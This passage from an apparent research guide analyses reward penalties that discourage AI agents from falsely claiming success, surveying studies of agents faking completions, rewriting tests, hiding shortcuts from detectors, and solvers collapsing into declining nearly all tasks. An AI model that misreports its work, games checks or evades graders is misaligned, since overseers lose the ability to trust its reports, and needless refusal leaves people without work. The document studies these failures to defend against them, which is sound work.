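Someone training an agent shouldn't copy the group-dependent reward unchanged. If one attempt at a refund succeeds, an honest failure report in the same group would earn −1, the same as a false claim that the grader catches. A false claim that the grader misses would earn +1, so faking would earn more on average than honest reporting on every task that the agent sometimes solves. A safer version would keep the honest report at 0 in those groups and the false claim at −*P*.

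All these experiments concern answers to questions, not agents' reports of their own work. The graders also had a reference answer for each question, so they probably missed few errors. None of the three studies tested what happens when the grader misses a large share of false claims.

### Penalties on verifiable actions

Agents trained only on outcomes behave as the reward formulas predict. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that when a task's tools were unavailable, agents trained by reinforcement learning recognised from the error messages that something had failed but still tended to force a completion. The paper attributes this to rewards that give no incentive to stop when a task is infeasible.

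Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalized specific bad actions that a simple program can verify, such as a destructive command. They applied each penalty to the action that caused it, not to the whole episode. On TerminalBench, where an agent works through a command line, a 4-billion-parameter model committed 3.71 violations per episode when rewarded for the outcome alone and 0.66 when the penalty was added. It also took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. A penalty therefore needn't make an agent passive, but the model succeeded too rarely for the test to show much about the effect on real work.

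A penalty without a reward for success made the agent passive. When Li and Shi penalised a 30-billion-parameter model for failed steps in mathematical proofs and gave it no other reward, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. They call this the inaction trap, because the surest way to avoid a penalised step is to take no steps. A milder version appeared in airline customer service, where general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop making the risky calls within a few iterations.

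From these experiments they draw four design rules. The right-hand column applies them to false success claims, which they did not test.

| Design rule | For a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Penalise a bad action that a program can verify, not a lack of progress | Penalise "refund issued" when no payment exists, not the failure to issue it |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main incentive | Keep paying 1 for a real refund |
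| Pair the penalty with a credit for the right action | Give a small credit, once per episode, for looking up the payment before reporting |
| Make sure the agent sometimes takes the right action, and that it can't fool the check | Start with a few example failure reports, and check the bank record, not the wording |

Silence about a gap is awkward to penalise under the first rule because it is an omission. The required status report suggested earlier solves this by giving the grader a concrete false statement to penalise.

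Li and Shi also normalise the outcome rewards and the penalties separately before adding them, so that neither dominates the total. In the earlier group of four refund attempts, the outcome scores would be 1.73 for the true success and −0.58 for each of the others. The penalty scores would be −1 for each false claim and +1 for the other two attempts. The totals would be 2.73 for the true success, 0.42 for the honest failure and −1.58 for each false claim. Success scores well above honest failure however large *P* is.

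The designer can then multiply the penalty scores by a weight *w* before adding them. For a lone fake among honest reports, the average score becomes proportional to (1 − *d*) − *dw*, so *w* takes the place of *P* in the deterrence formula. At a catch rate of 0.4, any *w* above 1.5 gives the fake a negative average score. Separate scores are therefore a good choice when the training code has to divide by the standard deviation.

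One of their experiments also suggests that even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt training. They replaced the program that checks the rules with a language model, which caught every violation but flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained with the program averaged 0.38 violations per episode, while agents trained with the language model averaged 0.94 and completed no tasks. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because agents trained with the program had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one successful run out of three would produce.

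Rules about actions can't replace a check on the final report. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 search results and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still requested only 100 results, so the new default had no effect. The agent's claim about the result was false, but no single action was forbidden or harmful.

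### A detector of cheating as a training penalty

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to penalising fakes directly in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems in which the agent could edit both its solution and the tests. It earned a reward of 1 if the visible tests passed, so it could succeed by rewriting them. A detector used the model's internal activations to score each attempt from 0 to 1 for cheating, and training subtracted this score, multiplied by a weight, from the reward.

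If the detector is certain, a cheating attempt that passes the tests earns 1 minus the weight, so a weight of 2 corresponds to *P* = 1 and a weight of 10 to *P* = 9. The table shows one training variant's results on problems that weren't in the training data.

| Weight | Corresponding *P* | Cheating, as a share of passes | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 8.2% |
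| 0.5 | −0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a weight of 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 0.5, more than an honest failure, and the deduction had almost no effect. With a near-perfect detector, the deterrence minimum is about *P* = 0, which is where the first clear improvement appears. In another training variant, the cheating rate was 2.4% at a weight of 2 and 4.7% at a weight of 10, with 28.7% honest passes in both, so going well beyond the minimum brought no visible gain. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain this if it makes a large penalty act like a small one, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

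A weak penalty may also work if training runs longer. When Jiang and colleagues continued training at a weight of 1 for 260 to 360 steps instead of 120, cheating fell to zero. At a weight of 0.5, the detector still performed worse than the alternative they compared it with.

The choice of detector mattered more than the difference between weights of 2 and 10. When a simple text classifier supplied a penalty with a weight of 10, the agent learned to write its shortcuts without the telltale comments. By step 240, the classifier missed nearly all of them, and cheating made up 46% of passing attempts in training. The activation-based detector, which was not used to train the agent in that run, flagged 96% of those shortcuts.

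Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to false success claims. The instructions told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so cheating didn't clearly violate them. The penalty also covered only shortcuts, not mistakes. Roughly 27 to 32% of attempts passed the tests honestly, but only 16 to 17% of attempts did so and also passed hidden tests. At least a third of the honest passes were therefore wrong, like the invented bug fix, but they contained no shortcut for the detector to flag.

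### False verdicts about code

Bottman and Oblomkov also ran an experiment in which the false statement itself earned the reward. Two small models had to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even for a buggy function, as if no test had covered the bug. Answering "buggy" earned a larger reward, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed.

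| Average reward for honesty on buggy functions, relative to the false claim | Result after about 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Both models almost always called buggy functions correct |
| 1.25 | Honesty first fell nearly to zero and was still recovering |
| 2 | Both models identified buggy functions without condemning more of the correct ones |
| 3 | Both models called about half of the correct functions buggy |

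The temporary fall at a ratio of 1.25 happened because "correct" was the right answer for half of the functions, and rewarding it there also made the model say it more often about the buggy ones, as happened with "it follows" in the logic puzzles. If rewards for true success claims affect an agent in the same way, a penalty only slightly above the minimum needed for deterrence might not be enough early in training. At a ratio of 3, the model instead started calling working functions buggy. An agent making the same mistake would report failure on tasks it had solved.

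These experiments are mostly single runs with models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they changed the reward for honesty instead of adding a penalty. They are still among the closest published tests of the problem. The other experiments with agents and code penalise forbidden actions or shortcuts, and those on question answering penalise wrong answers. The effect of penalising false completion claims when training a large agent remains largely untested.

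### Choosing the training settings

The designer should first check whether the training code divides by each group's standard deviation. If it does, changing *P* from 5 to 50 will do little, and the designer should either turn the division off or score outcomes and penalties separately. Turning it off makes the most sense when the grader raises few false alarms.

Without division by the group's standard deviation, scaling down all the rewards keeps any single update from being too large. For bug fixes, dividing by 5 turns the rewards of 1, 0 and −5.25 into 0.2, 0 and −1.05. Bug fixes and refunds can have different divisors, because dividing all of a task's rewards by the same number doesn't change its confidence threshold. Scaling down also shrinks the reward for real work, so the agent learns more slowly, and other terms in the training objective, such as one that keeps the model close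 to its starting version, become relatively stronger. If the code does divide by the standard deviation, scaling has no effect on the scores.

The penalty can reasonably start small and increase over training, since an agent that rarely succeeds has little to lose by giving up. But it should start clearly above the minimum needed to deter faking. At a catch rate of 0.8, for example, it could start at 1 and rise to 5.25. Starting with no penalty is risky because honest reports may disappear before the penalty is introduced. When Gao and colleagues used only a 1-or-0 reward in their first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and never started again in the second stage.

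Every group should also contain different kinds of outcomes, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Three kinds of group cause trouble:

- If all attempts earn the same reward, the group teaches nothing. Chen and colleagues found that this would have happened on 38% of their training tasks if they had not given partial credit for incomplete work.
- If all attempts are fakes, the ones that the grader misses get positive scores and the ones that it catches get negative scores. Training then teaches the agent to fake in ways that the grader misses.
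- If the group contains only caught fakes and honest failures, it pushes the agent toward giving up as well as toward honesty.

Choosing better tasks and making more attempts per task both help. An agent has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts at a task it solves 10% of the time, compared with a 10% chance at a task it solves 25% of the time. If it reports failure honestly in 5% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including an honest report, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

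More sampling won't help if the agent almost never reports failure. On the mathematics questions, the Granite model that Jha and colleagues started with said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone reduced this to zero. Training the model first on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know" gave reinforcement learning some of these answers to reward. A few written examples of honest failure reports could do the same for an agent, but too many could make it prone to giving up even before reinforcement learning begins.

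A designer can measure this before training by sampling a few hundred groups from the untrained agent and counting how many contain a true success, a fake and an honest failure. If most groups lack a true success, easier tasks will help more than changing the penalty.

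## Checking that the penalty worked and adjusting it

An agent's average reward can rise without the agent becoming more honest, because it may only have learned what the grader misses. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates environments for agents. It learned to add assurances of success to the tool results it predicted, and a judge gave it higher scores although its predictions were no more accurate. The designer should therefore test the trained agent on fresh tasks, using a stronger grader than the one that set its rewards.

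### What to measure

Any one of these three measures can improve while another gets worse, so the designer needs all of them:

- the share of failures that the agent reports as success
- the share of solvable tasks that the agent gives up
- the principal's average value per task, which is the number of true successes minus *D* times the number of false claims, divided by the number of tasks

Suppose that the coding agent attempts 1,000 bug fixes before training with the penalty and another 1,000 afterwards, with *D* = 4 and *h* = 0:

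| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 600 | 560 |
| False claims | 300 | 30 |
| Honest failure reports | 100 | 410 |
| Failures reported as success | 75% | 7% |
| Principal's total value | 600 − 300 × 4 = −600 | 560 − 30 × 4 = +440 |

The company is 1,040 units better off with the new agent, even though the success rate fell from 60% to 56% and a comparison based on success alone would favour the old agent. The new agent had 40 fewer successes but made 270 fewer false claims, so the company would be better off with it at any *D* above about 0.15.

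An agent that reported failure on all 1,000 tasks would have a total value of 0, which is also higher than −600. It would make no false claims, so a designer who tracked only false claims would prefer it to the agent worth +440.

The same counts would be much less reassuring for refunds. With *D* = 19, the total rises from −5,100 to −10, so even with a tenth as many false claims, the agent is still no better for the shop than having no agent. The estimate is also less certain, because a difference of a few false claims changes the total a lot. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% margin of error after training is about ±57 for the bug fixes and ±209 for the refunds, so high-stakes tasks need larger tests.

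*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting verified solutions separately from submissions, and including tasks that test whether an agent can abstain. It cites an analysis of 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks, in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. The analysis covers just four models, but it illustrates why the number of submissions is a poor measure of how many tasks a model solved.

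The test tasks used before and after training should be equally hard. In AppWorld, Advani found that agents falsely reported success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. A harder second test could therefore make an agent look more honest even if its honesty had not changed.

It is also worth testing kinds of reporting that the reward didn't cover. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents on collective rewards and found that they kept refusing to approve unsafe products or join an attack. But in two of three oversight scenarios, they became less likely to report the problem to humans as training went on. One suggested explanation is that training never rewarded such reports, though the experiments didn't isolate the cause.

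### Which failure reports were justified

The 410 honest failure reports in the example could include tasks that the agent could have solved. To estimate how many, the designer can make the agent keep working on a random sample of them, as in training. If 12 of 100 such attempts succeed, the agent gave up on about 49 solvable tasks, or 8% of the 609 that it solved or could have solved.

The agent may have been right to give up on those 49 tasks. If it had finished its work and couldn't tell the good repairs from the bad ones, claiming success on all 410 would have scored 49 − 361 × 4 = −1,395. If it stopped without trying, the attempts might have used more resources than they were worth. The designer should worry about the share of solvable tasks given up mainly when it rises on tasks that the agent used to solve reliably, or when a quick check would have identified the successes.

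One attempt per task isn't enough to decide whether the task is solvable. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), language models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets. Across the models and ways of working, 81% of the tasks were solved in at least one of three attempts, but only 54% were solved in all three.

### How a stronger grader changes the count

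The same study shows how many false claims a reasonable grader can miss. The original grader measured each finished part and compared it with the specification. Rodrigues and colleagues then added checks on details such as hole depth and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. Agents had reported 48 parts as finished that looked usable but were wrong. The original grader had passed 17 of them, so it caught at most 65%. In one case, the holes in an 8 mm plate were only 5 mm deep.

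A stricter grader can be wrong too. A mechanical engineer judged 81 of the parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and disagreed with the grader on 14. Ten of those disagreements came from a single bracket whose specification allowed two readings. Ambiguous specifications like this one make honest agents look dishonest, so the designer should reword or remove such tasks before comparing results. The engineer was one of the paper's authors, so an outside expert would have made the check more convincing.

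We can also assign values to the real outcomes for the parts. The table below uses the *D* of 4 from the bug fix and counts claims about code that produced no usable part as harmless, because the user would notice at once. Each row covers 156 attempts.

| Way of working | True claims | False claims about usable-looking parts | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 98 | 22 | 10 |
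| Agent must see measurements before claiming | 121 | 5 | 101 |
| Separate checker approves the part | 85 | 4 | 69 |

The separate checker allowed the fewest false claims, but it also held back 11 correct parts, and the agents built fewer correct parts in the first place. The rule about measurements was worth more overall and involved no training or penalty.

A designer who introduces such a rule and a penalty together won't know which one helped. Rodrigues and colleagues separated the rule's effect from that of the measurements by giving agents the same measurements but letting them claim success before seeing measurements of their final version. False claims about usable-looking parts rose from 5 to 14, and the share of claims that were true fell from 96% to 68%. Likewise, the clearest test of a penalty is a second training run with the same tasks, tools and number of steps but no penalty.

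### When fewer fakes lead to less checking

A penalty that works can change the loss it was based on. The bug fix's *D* of 4 depends on people catching half of the false claims, but they may stop checking once most claims are true.

Suppose that checking a claimed fix costs 0.06, or about two minutes of a developer's time, and that it catches half of the fakes. Catching a fake reduces the loss from 7 to 1. If a share *b* of claims is false, checking saves an average of

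*b* × 0.5 × (7 − 1) = 3*b*

per claim. It is worth doing only while 3*b* is more than 0.06, which means while more than 2% of claims are false.

In the example of 1,000 bug fixes, 33% of claims were false before training and 5% afterwards, so checking was still worthwhile. If further training lowers the share to 1%, a check saves 0.03 and costs 0.06, and the company has good reason to stop. Every false claim then slips through, so *D* rises from 4 to 7. At a catch rate of 0.8, the loss-tracking penalty becomes

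(1 + 7)/0.8 − 1 = 9

instead of 5.25. The confidence threshold also rises, from 0.80 to 0.875. An agent still trained with the old penalty would claim success on a repair that it considers 82% likely to work, although such a claim now loses the company 0.18 × 7 − 0.82 = 0.44 on average.

The company is still better off having stopped checking, because false claims are rare, even though each one does more damage than before. With 1% of claims false, checking every claim costs 0.06 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.10 per claim, including the remaining losses, while checking none costs 0.07.

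The greater danger is that the company won't notice if false claims become common again, for instance after a model update or on a new kind of task. A small random check guards against this cheaply. Checking 50 of every 1,000 claims costs an average of 0.003 per claim. If the share of false claims rose to 10%, those checks would have a 92% chance of catching at least one.

A designer who expects checking to stop can calculate the penalty with *u* = 1 from the start. For the refund, this raises *D* only from 19 to 21 and the penalty from 24 to 26.5, because the shop catches just one false claim in ten.

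### Why a penalty can weaken an auditor

The same problem can arise during training if the grader is a model that also learns from rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers.

In their basic model, the auditor earns a reward for challenging a wrong answer, loses something for challenging a right one, and pays a cost for every challenge. Suppose that these amounts are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If a share *a* of answers is right, a challenge earns on average

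(1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.5*a*

This is positive only while fewer than 60% of answers are right, so the auditor has less reason to challenge anything as the solver improves.

A similar calculation applies to the solver. Suppose that it gains 0.5 from a persuasive wrong answer and loses 2 if the auditor challenges that answer. The solver then benefits on average from wrong answers whenever the auditor challenges fewer than 25% of them. If the loss rises to 5, a challenge rate of 10% is enough to remove this benefit.

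When neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the larger penalty has lowered the rate of challenges from 25% to 10%, but the share of right answers is still 60%. That share depends only on the auditor's rewards, so punishing the solver more doesn't improve it. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. The problem may be smaller in practice, because according to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments with people found that higher punishment does reduce inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

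The paradox applies to graders that training can change and to people with limited time. In the bug-fix example, if the company resumed checking whenever more than 2% of claims were false, and the agent learned from those checks, the rate of false claims could settle near 2% whatever the penalty. The paradox doesn't apply to a fixed program that looks up a payment or runs a set of tests, because the program's catch rate doesn't depend on how often it finds something.

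### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on programming problems. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The solver and auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

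The experiment kept the rewards used in training separate from the principal's values, which were:

| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed by the auditor | −1.0 |

Agarwal and colleagues say that the order of these values matters more than their size. Still, the sizes affect the results. Compared with declining, a missed wrong program loses 1.1 and a correct one gains 0.9, so *D* is about 1.2, much lower than for the bug fix or the refund. In the table, a caught wrong program is also worth more than declining. If the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs, the principal does better with a solver that submits a wrong program than with one that admits it can't solve the problem.

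One set of fixed rewards led to the failure the theory predicts. The solver earned 1 for a correct program, lost 1 for a wrong one the auditor caught, and earned 0.1 for declining or for getting a wrong one past the auditor. The auditor earned 1 for a catch but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. It earned 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program and lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one. Partway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. The solver then risked almost nothing by submitting a doubtful program, because an uncaught wrong one earned as much as declining.

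To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues let a controller change the rewards during training. It chose among eight sets of rewards, some of which paid more for declining, punished errors more or encouraged the auditor to speak up. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The controller picked a set of rewards, favouring those that had recently produced high value for the principal but sometimes trying others.
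2. The solver trained for 75 steps with GRPO while the auditor stayed fixed.
3. The auditor trained for 75 steps while the solver stayed fixed.
4. The controller measured the principal's value on separate problems and updated its estimate for that set of rewards.

The main result was the share of all answers that were wrong programs, which the paper calls the hallucination rate. It started at 0.619.

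| Training | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Rewards chosen by the controller | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards described above | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 1 or 0 for each model | 0.608 |
| Solver alone, 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise | 0.622 |

The solver trained with the controller mostly declined problems it couldn't solve. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer everything, it failed 58% of all the problems but 86% of those it had declined. It could therefore have solved about one in seven of the problems it declined.

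It is less clear that choosing the rewards adaptively caused the improvement. The controller used each of the eight reward sets 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. This is close to what random choice would have produced. Averaged over the run, declining earned about 0.17 and a wrong program that the auditor missed earned about 0.02, so the mix favoured declining more than either fixed scheme did. A run with those averages as fixed rewards would have shown whether adapting the rewards helped, but the fixed-reward runs used other values.

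The improvement also carried over only partly to new problems. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks, the hallucination rate was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for the model trained with fixed rewards of 1 or 0. But the principal's value was lower than with that model, the solver trained alone, or the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver declining too often for the new mix of problems.

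That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver gave up almost no correct programs by declining. When it was forced to answer the problems it had declined, it failed 99% of them. The values in the table probably contributed, since they give the other systems 0.5 for each wrong program that the auditor caught. The ranking might have been different if declining had been worth 0 and every false claim had counted as a loss, as in the bug-fix example.

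A further run shows how easily a reward for declining can lead a model to decline almost everything. Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. Attempting a problem therefore had a higher average reward than declining whenever the chance of success was above 10%. Yet the solver ended up declining 97.5% of the validation problems and solving 1.5%, and it declined all 400 problems on LiveCodeBench.

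The collapse suggests that even a small *h* can be risky, although the solver in this run could get the 0.1 without giving any useful details. It also shows why the principal should value an honest failure at zero. On the paper's scale, the collapsed solver scored about 0.10 per validation problem, while the model trained with fixed rewards of 1 or 0 stayed near zero.

All the main results come from one training run per method with a 7-billion-parameter model, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap. The solver also didn't report on its own work. Submitting a program counted as claiming it was correct, whereas an agent can describe a failed repair in many ways.

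### Fakes that hide from the grader

Penalising whatever a detector flags can teach an agent to hide false claims instead of making fewer of them, a risk mentioned in the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025).

One response is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only for evaluation. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, such a detector still caught nearly all the shortcuts that the training classifier had begun to miss. If the training grader flags fewer claims over time and the held-out detector doesn't, the agent has probably learned to evade the grader.

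The held-out detector stays useful only while its verdicts don't set rewards. Using its verdicts to choose among finished training runs also favours agents that evade it, though far less than using them to set rewards over thousands of episodes would. The detector can also miss the same faked completions as the training grader, so a person should still review some of the claims that both accept, or check them against the actual outcome.

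Another response is to reward honesty in a separate report, as with OpenAI's confessions, so that the agent has less reason to hide a fake in that report. But the model that scores the confession still has to tell whether it is true. If the fake is good enough to fool that model, the agent can deny faking and get the reward for honesty as well.

Confessions may therefore be most useful as an extra measurement. A designer could disable the payment tool on some test tasks, collect the reports that falsely claim a refund, and count how many of these the agent admits are false in its confessions. If it admits 80 out of 100, the confessions contain information missing from the main reports. The agent may admit a smaller share of less obvious failures.

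### What to adjust

The right change depends on which measure is poor and on whether the training grader sees the problem:

| Result on fresh tasks | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many false claims, most of which the training grader flags | The penalty is too small, or the training code rescales it | Check the rescaling, then raise *P* |
| Many false claims, most of which the training grader passes | The agent has learned the grader's gaps | Improve the grader and estimate *d* again |
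| Many solvable tasks given up | False alarms, a high *h* or too many hard tasks | Measure *f* first, then lower *h* or add easier tasks |
| Few false claims, and people check less | *D* has risen | Recalculate *P* with the new *u* |

The catch rate needs a new estimate after every long period of training, because the remaining fakes tend to be the ones the grader misses. Suppose the training grader flags 12 of the 30 false claims left in the bug-fix example. Its catch rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the loss-tracking penalty from 5.25 to 11.5. With only 30 claims, the true rate could be from about 0.25 to 0.6.

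Detectors also become outdated as models change. Advani trained a text classifier on customer-service conversations with models from 2024 and tested it on newer models. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with about 0.83 for a classifier trained on the newer models and tested on new tasks. A designer who moves to a new base model should measure *d* and *f* again before reusing an old penalty.

Adjusting the penalty too often can do more harm than good, because the agent needs time to respond to each change. With about the same total amount of training, Agarwal and colleagues got better results from 40 rounds of 150 steps per model than from 160 rounds of 38. They ran each schedule only once, so this doesn't establish the best interval. But if a designer changes the penalty before the agent has adapted to the previous one, the measurements will reflect the effects of both.
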